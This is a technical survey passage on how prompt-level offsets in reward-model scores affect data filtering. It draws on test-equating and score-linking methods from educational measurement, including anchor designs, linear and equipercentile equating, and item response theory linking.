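The researchers trained three versions of a reward model on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One used the full loss with the correct mean ratings, one used mean ratings shuffled between prompts, and one left out the loss's second term. They trained each version five times at two model sizes and tested it on 1,123 other prompts. Random selection would have given a mean rating of 2.85 on these prompts, and selection by the ratings themselves would have given 3.81.

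| Mean ratings in training | Kept set, 1.7B model | Accuracy within prompts, 1.7B | Kept set, 0.6B model | Accuracy within prompts, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| Left out | 3.23 | 76.1% | 3.20 | 74.2% |

The version with correct means selected the best set in all five runs at both model sizes. For the larger model, it achieved 52% of the possible improvement over random selection, compared with 39% for the version without means. However, the version without means was the most accurate within prompts. The results from the shuffled version rule out the explanation that any target for the mean would have helped.

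A second experiment used 6,667 pairs of responses from HelpSteer2, a later dataset with ratings on the same scale. The larger model trained with correct means selected a set rated 0.18 points higher than the set selected by the model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. It was also slightly more accurate within prompts in this experiment, so better prompt means may not account for the whole difference. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tuned the settings for the version with correct means and reused them for the versions with the means shuffled or left out, which may also have favored the correct-mean version.

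Higher ratings in the kept set are only useful for training if they lead to a better policy, and there is no evidence yet that they do. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on preference data filtered by either raw or centered scores. The two filters kept quite different data, but the resulting policies each won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the starting model, and neither did detectably better than the other. The test was too weak to show that they were equally good. In one version, the AI judges gave the same verdict on at most 27% of the prompts when the order of the responses was swapped.

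### How much of the difference is error

The prompt-level differences are useful on HelpSteer, but they also contain a lot of error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated the best selection possible without changing any model's order within prompts. Using that selection instead of raw scores would raise the mean rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points, while also correcting the order within prompts would add only another 0.04 to 0.06. The estimate is generous because the ideal selection also benefits from chance variation in the ratings, but it suggests that wrong comparisons between prompts harm pooled selection much more than wrong comparisons within them.

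Differences between prompts also account for a larger share of the variance in reward scores than in human ratings. On HelpSteer, the share was 26% for the ratings and 45% to 65% for 18 reward models and judges. Part of this gap may come from noise in the ratings, because only one annotator rated each response and random errors add variance within prompts. Correcting for this noise raises the human share to between 32% and 55%, depending on how reliable the annotators were.

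On HelpSteer2, the human share was about zero, while the six main reward models had shares of 34% to 64%. Noise can't explain this gap. Either the responses to different prompts were about equally good on average, or the raters graded each response relative to the other response to the same prompt. Relative grading is plausible because HelpSteer2's raters saw the two responses in sequence, but the datasets also differ in their raters and in the models that wrote the responses, so the cause is uncertain.

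Another test replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, such as "Please respond", before scoring. Large differences remained between the groups of responses to different prompts, so they don't come only from the prompt text. Responses to one prompt share a topic and often a style, and a reward model may favor some topics and styles over others. But the remaining differences had little relation to human ratings. On HelpSteer, the correlation across prompts between a model's mean score and the mean human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts and −0.03 to 0.15 with the generic one.

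If much of the prompt-level part is error, giving it less weight might help. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this by fitting separate weights to the reference mean and to each response's distance from it on half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, the fitted scores did not clearly improve on raw scores, changing the mean rating of the kept set by between −0.01 and +0.02 points. Reducing the weight equally for all prompts evidently removes information along with error, so a correction would have to identify which prompts have the wrong offset.

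### When an offset attaches to a format

*Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt-level part of the score as a bias, out of concern that an offset may attach to the format of the responses instead of to the prompt. Suppose the training data pairs requests for technical articles only with technical articles, and requests for advertisements only with advertisements. Scoring every article 3 points too high doesn't change the training loss, because the loss only compares articles with other articles. But during reinforcement learning, a policy may answer a request for an advertisement with an article. If the extra 3 points go with the format, the article can outscore a proper advertisement, and the policy learns to write articles whatever the user asks for.

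In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. A standard reward model gave −3.01 to a technical article and −3.15 to an advertisement, so the response in the wrong format scored slightly higher. An offset that looked harmless in the training data had led to an error in ranking responses to the same prompt.

Their remedy adds a small output layer that predicts an offset C from the prompt. The training loss gains a penalty proportional to

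(r(x, y_w) − C)² + (r(x, y_l) − C)²,

which pulls C towards the average of the two scores and both scores towards C. Reinforcement learning then uses r − C as the reward. With this method, the advertisement in the example scored −4.19 and the article −5.76. The subtraction itself can't have reversed their order, because C is the same for both responses. The change must come from training with the penalty, which discourages large differences in score between prompts and so leaves less of an offset to attach to a format.

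This method alone had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues used it to train a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the model scored higher than with standard training on a reading test (31.6 against 29.5) and a truthfulness test (38.5 against 36.6), but lower on hard reasoning tasks (31.0 against 31.7) and in conversation ratings (2.98 against 3.09). The reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 90% to 74%, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty lowers accuracy. A version that also corrected for response length did better, with a conversation rating of 3.67, but it's unclear from this result how much of the gain came from removing the offset.

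They also assume that, without the bias, different kinds of prompts would have similar average rewards. This may be reasonable for their dataset of writing tasks, in which the collected responses follow the requested format. It is wrong for HelpSteer, where average ratings differ between prompts and subtracting the prompt's average score would deprive a filter of useful information.

### Predicting the mean reward

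Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, found that a very simple method predicts a policy's mean reward on a new prompt fairly well, which would be impossible if the offsets were random. They had five language models answer 4,000 prompts 32 times each, with 1,000 prompts each from coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. Three reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss scored the responses. For each combination of language model and reward model, they used half of the prompts to fit a linear function from an embedding of the prompt, a list of 1,024 numbers representing its text, to the mean reward. They tested the function on the other half.

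The predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance in mean reward across the test prompts for one reward model, and 29% to 45% and 22% to 44% for the other two. Part of the explained variance came from differences between the four categories. Within mathematics, the predictions still explained 19% to 34% of the variance for the first reward model. For the other two, they explained at most 18%, and in one case they did worse than always guessing the average.

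Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two reasons why the offsets are so regular, and describe both as speculation. Training sets contain many prompts with few responses each, which may push a reward model towards one scale for all prompts because that generalizes more easily. Some responses, such as refusals, may also receive low scores whatever the prompt, which would give the prompts a common reference point.

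A predictable offset can still be an error. If a reward model gave every coding prompt 5 extra points, its mean rewards would become easier to predict but less comparable. In HelpSteer2, human ratings show almost no differences between prompts, yet Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could predict 7% to 31% of the variance in the reward models' prompt means from an embedding of the prompt. Much of what they predicted was probably systematic bias in the reward models, unless the raters missed real differences in quality.

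The main use that Hasanaliyev and colleagues propose doesn't depend on whether the offsets are right. They send each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted reward, minus a penalty for the model's running cost. All the candidates answer the same prompt, so the prompt's offset cancels, though its unit still affects how much extra cost a better answer can justify. This method gave a better trade-off between reward and cost than always using the same model or choosing at random. With two of the three reward models, it also beat a rule that used the best model for each prompt's known category.

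## What testing means by equating and linking

To correct the offsets between prompts, a developer would have to convert scores on one prompt into scores on another. Exam boards face a similar task every time they write a new version, or *form*, of an exam. They need new questions because candidates could learn the old ones in advance, but a new form is usually a little easier or harder than the last. By the end of 1918 the US Army had tested over 1.7 million men, many of them with an intelligence test that came in five forms, one of which proved harder than the others. In *A Framework and History for Score Linking*, Holland thinks the army probably used the scores from that form without any adjustment.

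*Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) describes two students who compete for a scholarship after taking different forms of a test. The one with the higher score may know more, or may have had the easier form. Equating adjusts the scores for the difficulty of each form, so that neither student benefits from taking an easier one. Exam boards usually set a reporting scale with the first form and convert scores from later forms to it. In Kolen's example, 28 points on the first form give a reported score of 14. The second form is one point easier throughout, so a 14 takes 29 points, and the third is one point easier again, so it takes 30.

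Equating therefore produces a scale adjusted for difficulty. The candidate with 30 points on the third form answered more questions correctly than the candidate with 28 on the first, but both receive a 14. A developer who filters responses by absolute quality needs a different kind of scale.

### Three ways to convert a score

In the simplest design, the exam board gives form X to a random half of a large group of candidates and form Y to the other half. The halves are about equally able, so any difference between their scores comes from the forms. (If the groups differ in ability, the board needs questions that both forms share.) Let μ be the mean score on a form and σ the standard deviation. Kolen describes three ways to convert a score x on form X into a score y on form Y:

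- Mean equating: y = x + (μ_Y − μ_X)
- Linear equating: y = μ_Y + (σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X)
- Equipercentile equating: y = G⁻¹(F(x)), where F(x) is the share of candidates who score x or less on X, and G is the same function for Y

Mean equating corrects only the offset. Linear equating also corrects the unit by matching standard scores, which per-prompt normalization also uses. Equipercentile equating corrects the shape of the score distribution as well, by pairing scores that the same share of candidates reach.

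Suppose form X has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, while form Y has a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 8. Mean equating adds 4 points to every score on X, so 60 becomes 64. Linear equating matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations from their form's mean, so 60, which is one standard deviation above the mean of X, becomes 62. The conversion is y = 0.8x + 14, which turns 40 into 46, leaves 70 unchanged and turns 80 into 78. Form X is harder than Y for candidates who score below 70 and easier for those who score above it, so adding the same number of points to every score can't correct for the difference.

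Linear and equipercentile equating agree if the two score distributions have the same shape. In the next table the shapes differ, but the means and standard deviations are the same as before. All candidates within each fifth get the same score.

| Fifth of candidates | Score on X | Score on Y (equipercentile result) | Linear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 35 | 40 | 42 |
| Second | 45 | 51 | 50 |
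| Middle | 50 | 57 | 54 |
| Fourth | 55 | 59 | 58 |
| Highest | 65 | 63 | 66 |

Linear equating gives the best candidates on X a 66, although nobody scored above 63 on Y, and the middle fifth lose 3 points. Kolen reports a milder case from two forms of the ACT Mathematics test, a 40-question American college admissions test, which over 3,000 candidates took in random groups. A 20 on one form corresponded to about 17 on the other. The linear and equipercentile results were similar in the middle of the range but differed at the extremes. This difference matters for rewards because a filter that keeps only the highest-scoring responses works at the top of the scale.

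Equipercentile equating needs larger samples than the other two methods, since few candidates have very high or very low scores. Because scores are whole numbers, a percentile on one form often falls between two possible scores on the other, so testing specialists interpolate between scores or smooth the distributions.

### From prediction to equating

These formulas can convert scores between any two tests, even a spelling test and a swimming test. What the converted scores mean depends on how similar the tests are, especially in their *construct*, the ability or quality a test measures. Holland divides links into three categories, which run from prediction through scale aligning to equating.

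*Prediction* is a best guess at a person's score on another test. American students often take a preliminary version of the SAT, a college admissions test, about a year before the SAT itself, and past records show which SAT scores usually follow from a given preliminary score. The linear formula is

y = μ_Y + ρ(σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X),

where ρ is the correlation between the two tests. If ρ is 0.5 in the example above, a 60 on X predicts a 58 on Y. Predicting in the other direction, a 58 on Y gives only 52.5 on X. Every prediction moves towards the mean, so two-way conversion by this method would make everyone look more average with each step.

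*Scale aligning* puts two tests on a common scale, usually by matching their score distributions in a reference group. Holland distinguishes several types.

| Type | Tests it joins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Battery scaling | different constructs, one group of candidates | mathematics and verbal sections of the SAT |
| Anchor scaling | different constructs, different groups | school subjects that candidates choose themselves |
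| Vertical scaling | one subject at different levels of difficulty | reading tests for successive school grades |
| Calibration | one construct, unequal reliability | short and full versions of a test |
| Concordance | similar constructs, difficulty and reliability, but different specifications | the SAT and the ACT |

Battery scaling supports the weakest claims. The SAT's owners chose scales that gave the mathematics and verbal scores the same distribution among students tested in 1990. A student whose mathematics score was higher than their verbal score could conclude that, relative to those students, they had done better in mathematics. But Holland insists that the link cannot meaningfully convert a mathematics score into a verbal one.

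A concordance links tests that are much more alike. For example, a concordance table between the SAT and the ACT was built with data from more than 100,000 students who took both. A college with a minimum score on one test can use the table to set a roughly equivalent minimum on the other. This isn't equating, because the two tests have different specifications and somewhat different content.

*Equating* is the strictest category. It uses the same formulas as scale aligning, but the converted scores must be interchangeable for every purpose, as if all candidates had taken the same test.

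### Five requirements for equating

Holland lists five conditions that testing specialists widely regard as necessary:

1. *Same construct.* Both tests measure the same thing.
2. *Equal reliability.* Chance affects the scores on both tests to the same degree.
3. *Symmetry.* Converting a score from X to Y and back returns the original score.
4. *Equity.* No candidate has a reason to prefer one test to the other.
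5. *Population invariance.* The conversion is the same whichever group of candidates supplies the data.

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) adds that the tests should be given under the same conditions, such as instructions, time limits and permitted aids, and that their reliability should be high as well as equal.

Mean, linear and equipercentile equating all satisfy symmetry, while prediction doesn't. Equal reliability is harder to achieve, and no conversion formula can create it. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) repeats the old advice that a weak candidate should choose the less reliable test. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and the candidate's true level is 50. If chance errors are normally distributed, the candidate passes about 2% of the time when their standard deviation is 5 and 16% when it is 10. A candidate whose true level is 70 should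 prefer the more reliable test, since the noisier one raises their risk of failing from 2% to 16%. Both tests give each candidate the right score on average, so matching averages isn't enough for equity.

Researchers can check population invariance directly by computing the conversion separately for each subgroup. The papers that von Davier and Liu (2006) collected in *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking* use a measure called the root mean squared difference:

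RMSD(x) = √(Σⱼ wⱼ [eⱼ(x) − e(x)]²) / σ_Y,

where e(x) is the conversion for the whole group, eⱼ(x) the conversion for subgroup j, and wⱼ the subgroup's weight. If a 60 on X becomes 62 for the whole group, but 61 for one half of the candidates and 63 for the other, the RMSD at that score is 1/8, or 0.125 standard deviations.

Specialists have long disagreed about whether invariance across groups is realistic. Holland quotes John Flanagan, who wrote in 1951 that comparability for all types of groups was "strictly and logically impossible", and William Angoff, who argued in 1971 that a conversion should not depend on which group's data produced it. For alternate forms of one exam, the evidence supports Angoff's view, at least approximately. Kolen cites two 1986 studies that found similar conversions for a wide range of groups. Flanagan's warning applies more strongly to tests that differ in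 content.

### Whether equity can hold exactly

Frederic Lord introduced the equity requirement and also gave the best-known argument that real tests can't meet it. In its strict form, equity means that at every level of ability, the converted scores on test X have the same distribution as the scores on test Y. Matching the distributions for the whole group doesn't guarantee this.

An example with unequal test lengths shows why one formula can't match both the average and the spread of every candidate's scores. Suppose X has 100 questions and Y has 25, all equally hard, and both report the percentage of right answers. A candidate with a 50% chance on each question averages 50 on both tests, but the standard deviation of their score is 5 on X and 10 on Y. Converting X scores to be as variable as this candidate's Y scores would mean doubling every score's distance from 50. A candidate who averages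 60 on both tests would then average 70 on the converted X scores.

Under Lord's theorem of 1980, observed scores on two test forms can be equated exactly only if both forms are perfectly reliable or the two are strictly parallel, meaning that every candidate has the same distribution of scores on both. No real test is perfectly reliable, so exact equating is possible only between strictly parallel forms, which need no conversion.

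van der Linden (2019), in *Lord’s Equity Theorem Revisited*, found an incorrect statistical assumption in Lord's proof, but showed that the theorem still holds because test scores are discrete. He also showed that relaxing the problem reverses the result. Two forms that measure the same ability can then always be equated, even if they differ in reliability or length. His earlier proposals use a separate conversion for each level of ability. Moses objects that such conversions probably violate population invariance and the principle of scoring everyone on a form by the same rule. They also have a practical drawback, since nobody knows a candidate's true ability in advance.

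Most practitioners settle for less than exact equity. *First-order equity* requires only that candidates at each level of ability have the same expected score on both forms after conversion, and *second-order equity* requires the same variance. Moses describes a theorem that linear equating achieves both if the forms are equally reliable and candidates' true scores on them are linearly related. He calls the requirements aspirational. That seems the right reading of Lord's result, because small violations of equity may not change any decision, but exam boards still have to show that the violations are small.

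### Three pairs of prompts

We can apply these requirements to rewards by treating a prompt as a test, a policy as a candidate, and the reward for one response as the candidate's score. Reliability is then how well a single reward reflects the policy's general level on such prompts. Judge errors and random variation between the policy's responses both lower reliability.

| Pair | Strongest link | Main obstacle to a stronger one |
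|---|---|---|
| Two similar arithmetic problems | equating, if each problem stands for a set | equity fails for single pass-or-fail scores |
| An arithmetic problem and a proof | vertical scaling, with intermediate problems | different constructs, equity |
| A proof and a poem | battery scaling | different constructs, population invariance |

Two problems can test the same skill under the same conditions and still have scores that can't be equated. Suppose an automatic checker marks the answers to 347 × 86 and 592 × 74. The only possible scores are 0 and 1, so any conversion that preserves their order leaves them unchanged. If a policy solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time, no conversion can remove its advantage on the first. As Lord's theorem implies, the scores are interchangeable only if each policy is equally likely to solve either problem, in which case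 they need no conversion.

Equating is much better suited to two sets of 50 such problems. Scores range from 0 to 50, the sets are about equally reliable, and ordinary equating can correct a modest difference in difficulty. So for pass-or-fail rewards, equating makes more sense between sets of prompts than between individual prompts.

Arithmetic problems and proofs are both mathematics, but arithmetic tests accurate calculation and proofs test the ability to find a valid argument. Giving the policies a calculator would raise their arithmetic scores and hardly affect their proof scores, so the conversion between the two sets of scores would depend on which policies supplied the data. Equity also fails, because a weak policy may solve nearly every multiplication problem and almost no proofs. Vertical scaling is still possible in principle. Testing programs link neighboring school grades through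 shared material and join these links into one scale, and a developer could similarly write problems of intermediate difficulty to link arithmetic to proofs. Without such problems, the developer could use only battery scaling.

Scores on a proof and a poem don't measure a common construct, so they can be compared only through a policy's standing in a reference group. The choice of group can greatly change the result. Suppose that general chat models have a mean reward of 0.3 on the proof and 0.6 on the poem, while models trained for mathematics have means of 0.7 and 0.5, and that all the standard deviations are 0.1. Linear conversion matches a reward of 0.5 on the proof to 0.8 on the poem in the first group, but to 0.3 in the second. More data would make both figures more precise but would not remove the difference between them. A developer can say that a policy is stronger at proofs than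 at poems relative to a named group of models, but not that a proof is as good as a poem.

### When a common scale proved infeasible

In 1997, President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests, and some opponents suggested linking existing tests instead, which meant putting their scores on a common scale. The US Congress asked the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, whether this was feasible for commercial tests, state tests and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what students know. The Council's committee concentrated on fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics, so it never had to compare one subject with another. It considered a link feasible only if the link was practical and the conclusions people would draw from it were valid.

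In an interim report of June 1998, the committee concluded that it wasn't feasible to put all these tests on a single scale or to report individual students' scores from them on the NAEP scale. Its final report of 1999 kept both conclusions and added that linking fewer tests wouldn't necessarily help unless they were very similar. The tests differed in content, format, margins of error, uses and consequences for students and schools, and a difference in any of these could make a link misleading. The committee gave a formula linking reading and mathematics as an extreme case, since mathematics results can't be interpreted in terms of reading skills.

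Some earlier links had worked for limited purposes. In North Carolina, 2,824 students answered questions from both the state mathematics test and NAEP. The link predicted statewide results with modest error, but it needed separate adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, so it was unsuitable for individual students. A link between two kinds of reward might similarly be good enough for comparing averages over many prompts but too unreliable for choosing individual responses.

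The best precedent for a successful link was the Anchor Test Study of the early 1970s, which put eight commercial reading tests on one scale. It cost a million dollars and involved about 200,000 students in its first phase. The tests had similar content, and the researchers could link them reasonably accurately, although the relationships between tests differed by racial group. The results were obsolete by the time they came out, mainly because the tests had changed.

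Links can also go out of date even when the tests stay the same. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores improved somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP. The Council attributed this to teaching gradually adapting to the state tests, which carried consequences, so that the same performance on NAEP came to correspond to a higher state score. Reinforcement learning adapts a policy to its reward far more directly, so a link estimated before training may no longer hold afterwards. *Uncommon Measures Revisited* (Dorans, 2020) restated the committee's conclusions in response to the many linking studies that had appeared since 1999.

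## How anchor items separate a hard test from a weak group

If one group averages 50 on form X of an exam and another averages 54 on form Y, form Y may be easier or the second group may be more able, and it's impossible to tell which from the two means alone. Unless the groups are equally able, the exam board needs something common to both, usually a set of questions that both groups answer, called the *anchor*.

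### Three ways to collect the data

In the *single group design*, the same people take both forms. Because their ability is the same on both, a difference in means must come from the forms or from the order in which people took them, since they may be tired by the second form or have learned from the first. A board can estimate the order effect by having half the group start with X and the other half with Y. Moses adds that the design lets a board measure how strongly scores on the two forms correlate, which is a direct check on whether they measure the same thing.

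The earlier equating examples used the *equivalent groups design*, in which chance decides which form each person takes. Boards often hand out the forms alternately, which makes the groups more alike than random assignment would. This design needs many more people than giving both forms to the same group, because chance differences between the groups affect the result. Suppose both forms have a standard deviation of 10 and their scores correlate at 0.8. If 100 people take both forms, the difference in means has a standard error of 0.63. Two random groups would need 500 people each for the same precision.

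Neither design suits a major admissions test. Cook and Eignor (1991), in *IRT Equating Methods*, point out that few candidates would sit two full forms of the SAT, and that giving an old form alongside the new one favors anyone who has seen the old questions.

The third design is called *nonequivalent groups with an anchor test*. Two different populations, such as this year's candidates and last year's, each take a different form of the test plus the same anchor. The anchor may be *internal*, counting towards the score, or *external*, a separate section that doesn't count. The SAT began to use anchors in 1941 and switched to equivalent groups with its redesign in 2016.

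| Design | What the two sets of scores share | What a difference in means can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Single group | the people | difficulty of the forms, order |
| Equivalent groups | the distribution of ability, apart from chance | difficulty of the forms, chance |
| Nonequivalent groups with an anchor | the anchor questions | difficulty of the forms, ability of the groups |

In the last design, the board uses the difference in anchor scores to estimate the difference in ability between the groups, and attributes the rest of the difference in means to the forms. The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software, says this step assumes that the anchor accounts for all of the difference in ability.

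### A worked example

Suppose group P takes form X and group Q takes form Y, with these results:

| Group | Form | Mean on form | Standard deviation on form | Mean on anchor | Standard deviation on anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | X | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Q | Y | 54 | 8 | 12 | 2 |

*Chained linear equating* uses the linear conversion twice. It converts form X to the anchor with the data from P, and the anchor to form Y with the data from Q:

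v = 10 + (2/10)(x − 50) = 0.2x

y = 54 + (8/2)(v − 12) = 4v + 6

Together these give y = 0.8x + 6. A 60 on X is one standard deviation above P's mean, so it corresponds to 12 on the anchor, which is Q's mean there and so corresponds to 54 on Y. With random groups, the same form means and standard deviations gave y = 0.8x + 14, which turned a 60 into 62. Using that formula here would make every converted score 8 points too high, because group Q leads by 2 points on the anchor and each anchor point corresponds to 4 points on Y.

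The anchor also shows that form Y is harder than form X. The chained conversion turns P's mean of 50 on X into 46 on Y, so P would be expected to score 4 points lower on Y. The raw means make Y look 4 points easier because group Q, which took Y, is stronger than P.

### Assumptions about scores that nobody observed

The 46 is a prediction because nobody in P took form Y. Nobody in Q took form X either, so every method for this design has to fill both gaps with assumptions. Von Davier and Liu's collection stresses that the data can't test these assumptions.

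Chained equating assumes that each of its two conversions would be the same in the other group. *Tucker's method* predicts form scores from anchor scores by linear regression. It assumes that, among people with the same anchor score, the average and spread of scores on a form would be the same in both groups. *Levine's method* makes its assumptions about true scores, the averages people would get over many repetitions of a test. It assumes that true scores on each form correlate perfectly with true scores on the anchor, that the line relating them is the same in both groups, and that chance errors are equally large in both.

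Kolen and Brennan (1987), in *Linear Equating Models for the Common-item Nonequivalent-Populations Design*, showed that Tucker's and Levine's methods use the same equations and differ only in the weight they give to group differences. Brennan (2006), in *Chained Linear Equating*, fitted the chained method into the same framework. If P is the group for which the board wants the conversion, P's estimated mean on form Y is

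μ_P(Y) = μ_Q(Y) + γ [μ_P(V) − μ_Q(V)],

where V is the anchor and γ is the number of points on Y that the method assigns to one anchor point. Let ρ be the correlation between Y and an internal anchor in group Q. Then γ is ρσ_Y/σ_V for Tucker, σ_Y/σ_V for the chained method and σ_Y/(ρσ_V) for Levine. With a correlation of 0.8, the example gives these results:

| Method | γ | Estimated mean of P on Y | 60 on X becomes |
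|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker | 3.2 | 47.6 | 55.6 |
| Chained | 4.0 | 46.0 | 54.0 |
| Levine | 5.0 | 44.0 | 52.0 |

The methods disagree because the anchor contains chance error. If one person from P and one from Q both score 12 on the anchor, and this is an average result in Q but a good one in P, the person from P is more likely to have been lucky and should be expected to do slightly worse on Y. Tucker's method predicts the same score for both, so it overestimates P's mean on Y. Levine's method corrects for the error, but it attributes any imperfect correlation between form and anchor to chance error. If the correlation is only 0.8 because the anchor covers different topics, that correction is unjustified.

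With a correlation of 1, all three methods would convert the 60 to 54. If both groups instead had the same mean and standard deviation on the anchor, all three would convert it to 62. *Notes on Linear Equating Methods for the Non-Equivalent-Groups Design* (von Davier, 2003) sets out theoretical conditions for such agreement. The methods disagree more when the anchor is weaker and when the groups are further apart, which is also when a board most needs the adjustment.

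Tucker's and Levine's methods also require choosing a target group, which can be any weighted mixture of P and Q. Kolen and Brennan prefer to give the new group all the weight because the result is easier to interpret, and report that the choice rarely matters much. In their example from a real exam with 125 questions, 30 of them common, the new group averaged 95.70 on the new form. Tucker's method estimated that the same group would have averaged 98.69 on the old form, so the new form was about 3 points harder for them.

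### Which method works best

Moses summarizes research showing that chained methods are less biased than Tucker-type methods and do better when the groups differ, but have larger random errors and do worse when the groups are similar. Puhan (2010), in *Chained Versus Post-Stratification Equating in a Linear Context*, similarly recommends chained linear or Levine equating if the groups differ in ability or the anchor's correlation with the test isn't very high.

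In the largest comparison, *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, Benton and Carroll (2025) tested 69 methods on 1,000 real exams, each taken by at least 5,000 candidates. They split every exam into two forms, X and Y, with some questions in common. Every candidate had answered every question, so they could calculate the correct conversion between the forms from the full data. They then gave each method only one group's answers to X and another group's answers to Y. The groups were either random or differed in ability by an average of about 0.4 or 0.8 standard deviations.

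When the groups differed most, Tucker's method was more biased than chained linear equating, and Levine's method was less biased than either. With random groups and small samples, variants of Tucker's method were the most accurate. Both results fit the theory. Most methods gave broadly similar results, but even the best was less accurate when the groups differed more. With 2,000 candidates per form and a quarter of each form in common, the best method's mean error was 0.44% of the available marks for random groups, 0.81% for moderately different groups and 1.40% for groups with a large difference.

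These figures probably overstate how well all the methods work. The two forms and the anchor came from one exam given on one day, so no question could leak or change in difficulty between the groups.

### Item response theory

Equating total scores treats a form as a single unit. *Item response theory* models the answer to each question, or *item*, and places people and items on one scale. In its *two-parameter model*, a person with ability θ answers item i correctly with probability

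P_i(θ) = σ(a_i(θ − b_i)),

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model, b_i is the item's difficulty, and a_i is its *discrimination*, which determines how steeply the probability rises with ability. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit of ability more raises the chance to 73% if the discrimination is 1, and to 88% if it is 2. With the same discrimination for every item, this becomes the *Rasch model*, which is in effect a Bradley–Terry contest between a person and an item.

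The scale has a free origin and a free unit. Suppose we change every ability to Aθ + B, every difficulty to Ab_i + B and every discrimination to a_i/A. Then

(a_i/A)(Aθ + B − Ab_i − B) = a_i(θ − b_i),

so every probability stays the same and no set of answers can favor one scale over the other. B is an offset and A changes the unit, as with reward scores. In the Rasch model only the offset is free.

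Software sets the scale by convention, often by giving the group under analysis a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a board analyzes the groups separately, each group therefore has its own scale. If Q's mean ability is one standard deviation above P's and both groups have the same spread, an item with a difficulty of 0 in P's analysis has a difficulty of −1 in Q's, because the two scales have different zero points.

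### Finding the linking constants

Common items reveal A and B, because each of them has a difficulty on both scales. The *mean/sigma method* chooses the constants that match the mean and standard deviation of these difficulties. Cook and Eignor give an example with 20 common items. Their difficulties have a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 1.06 in the first analysis, and 0.43 and 0.97 in the second. To convert the second scale to the first,

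A = 1.06/0.97 = 1.09 and B = 0.76 − 1.09 × 0.43 = 0.29.

The second group's average ability, 0 on its own scale, becomes 0.29 on the first group's scale, so the second group is somewhat more able. Its abilities also vary slightly more. Under the Rasch model, the board would only add 0.33, the difference between the mean difficulties.

The mean/sigma method ignores the discriminations, and a few badly estimated difficulties can distort it. Two alternatives compare the probabilities that the two analyses imply. For any trial values of A and B, let P_i(θ) be the probability of a correct answer to common item i according to the first analysis, and P_i*(θ) the probability according to the converted second analysis. The *Haebara method* chooses the constants that minimize

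Σ_θ Σ_i [P_i(θ) − P_i*(θ)]²,

which adds up the differences item by item over a range of abilities. The *Stocking–Lord method* minimizes

Σ_θ [Σ_i P_i(θ) − Σ_i P_i*(θ)]²,

which compares expected total scores on the common items. If one probability is 0.05 too high and another is 0.05 too low, they add 0.005 to Haebara's sum, but they cancel in Stocking and Lord's.

The evidence doesn't clearly favor either Stocking–Lord or Haebara. Benton and Carroll found Stocking–Lord slightly more accurate. Kang, Lu and Chang (2017) found Haebara better for building a pool of items, according to their abstract in the National Council on Measurement in Education's *Recent Scaling, Linking, & Equating Related Publications 2010–2022* (2022). Both studies generally got the best results from *concurrent calibration*, which analyzes both groups' answers together and so needs no linking constants.

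Once the items are on one scale, a person's estimated ability should be the same whichever form they took, apart from measurement error. Many boards still have to report scores on an older scale. They can find the ability at which the expected score on the new form equals the candidate's observed score, then add up the probabilities that someone with that ability would answer each item on the old form correctly. In Cook and Eignor's example, 45 points on the new form corresponds to an ability of 1.59 and an expected 43.3 points on the old form, which gives a reported score of 660.

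These models need enough data. When Benton and Carroll compared methods, extensions of the two-parameter model were the most accurate for groups of different ability if at least 500 people took each form. With 50 or 100 people, they sometimes produced very large errors, and methods based on the Rasch model or on simple curves were safer. Even with enough data, the tests must be similar. Cook and Eignor warn that some practitioners expect item response theory to equate tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability, which no method can do well.

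### Common items and common people

So far the link has been a set of items that different people answer, which is called *common-item linking*. In *common-person linking*, the same people take two tests that may have no items in common, as in the single group design, and their abilities provide the link.

Suppose 200 people take both tests and a board analyzes each test separately. Their estimated abilities have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2 on the first scale, and a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on the second. Matching the means and standard deviations gives A = 1.2 / 1.0 = 1.2 and B = 0.8 − 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.44. If the software sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 in both analyses, the scales already agree, as Cook and Eignor note. If A were known, one person who took both tests would be enough to estimate B, but estimating both A and B takes at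 least two people of different ability.

Common-item linking requires that the items are equally difficult, at a given ability, for both groups. Common-person linking requires that the people are equally able on both occasions, and practice, fatigue and forgetting can all violate this assumption. Estimates from a short test also usually vary more than those from a long one because they contain more chance error, so if we matched standard deviations, we would treat some of that error as a difference in unit. With reward scores, a fixed language model that answers two sets of prompts could serve as the common person.

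### How long and how representative an anchor must be

Moses repeats a long-standing rule that an anchor should have at least 20 items or 20% of the test's items. It should also cover the same content as the forms and have a similar average difficulty, though its items can vary less in difficulty.

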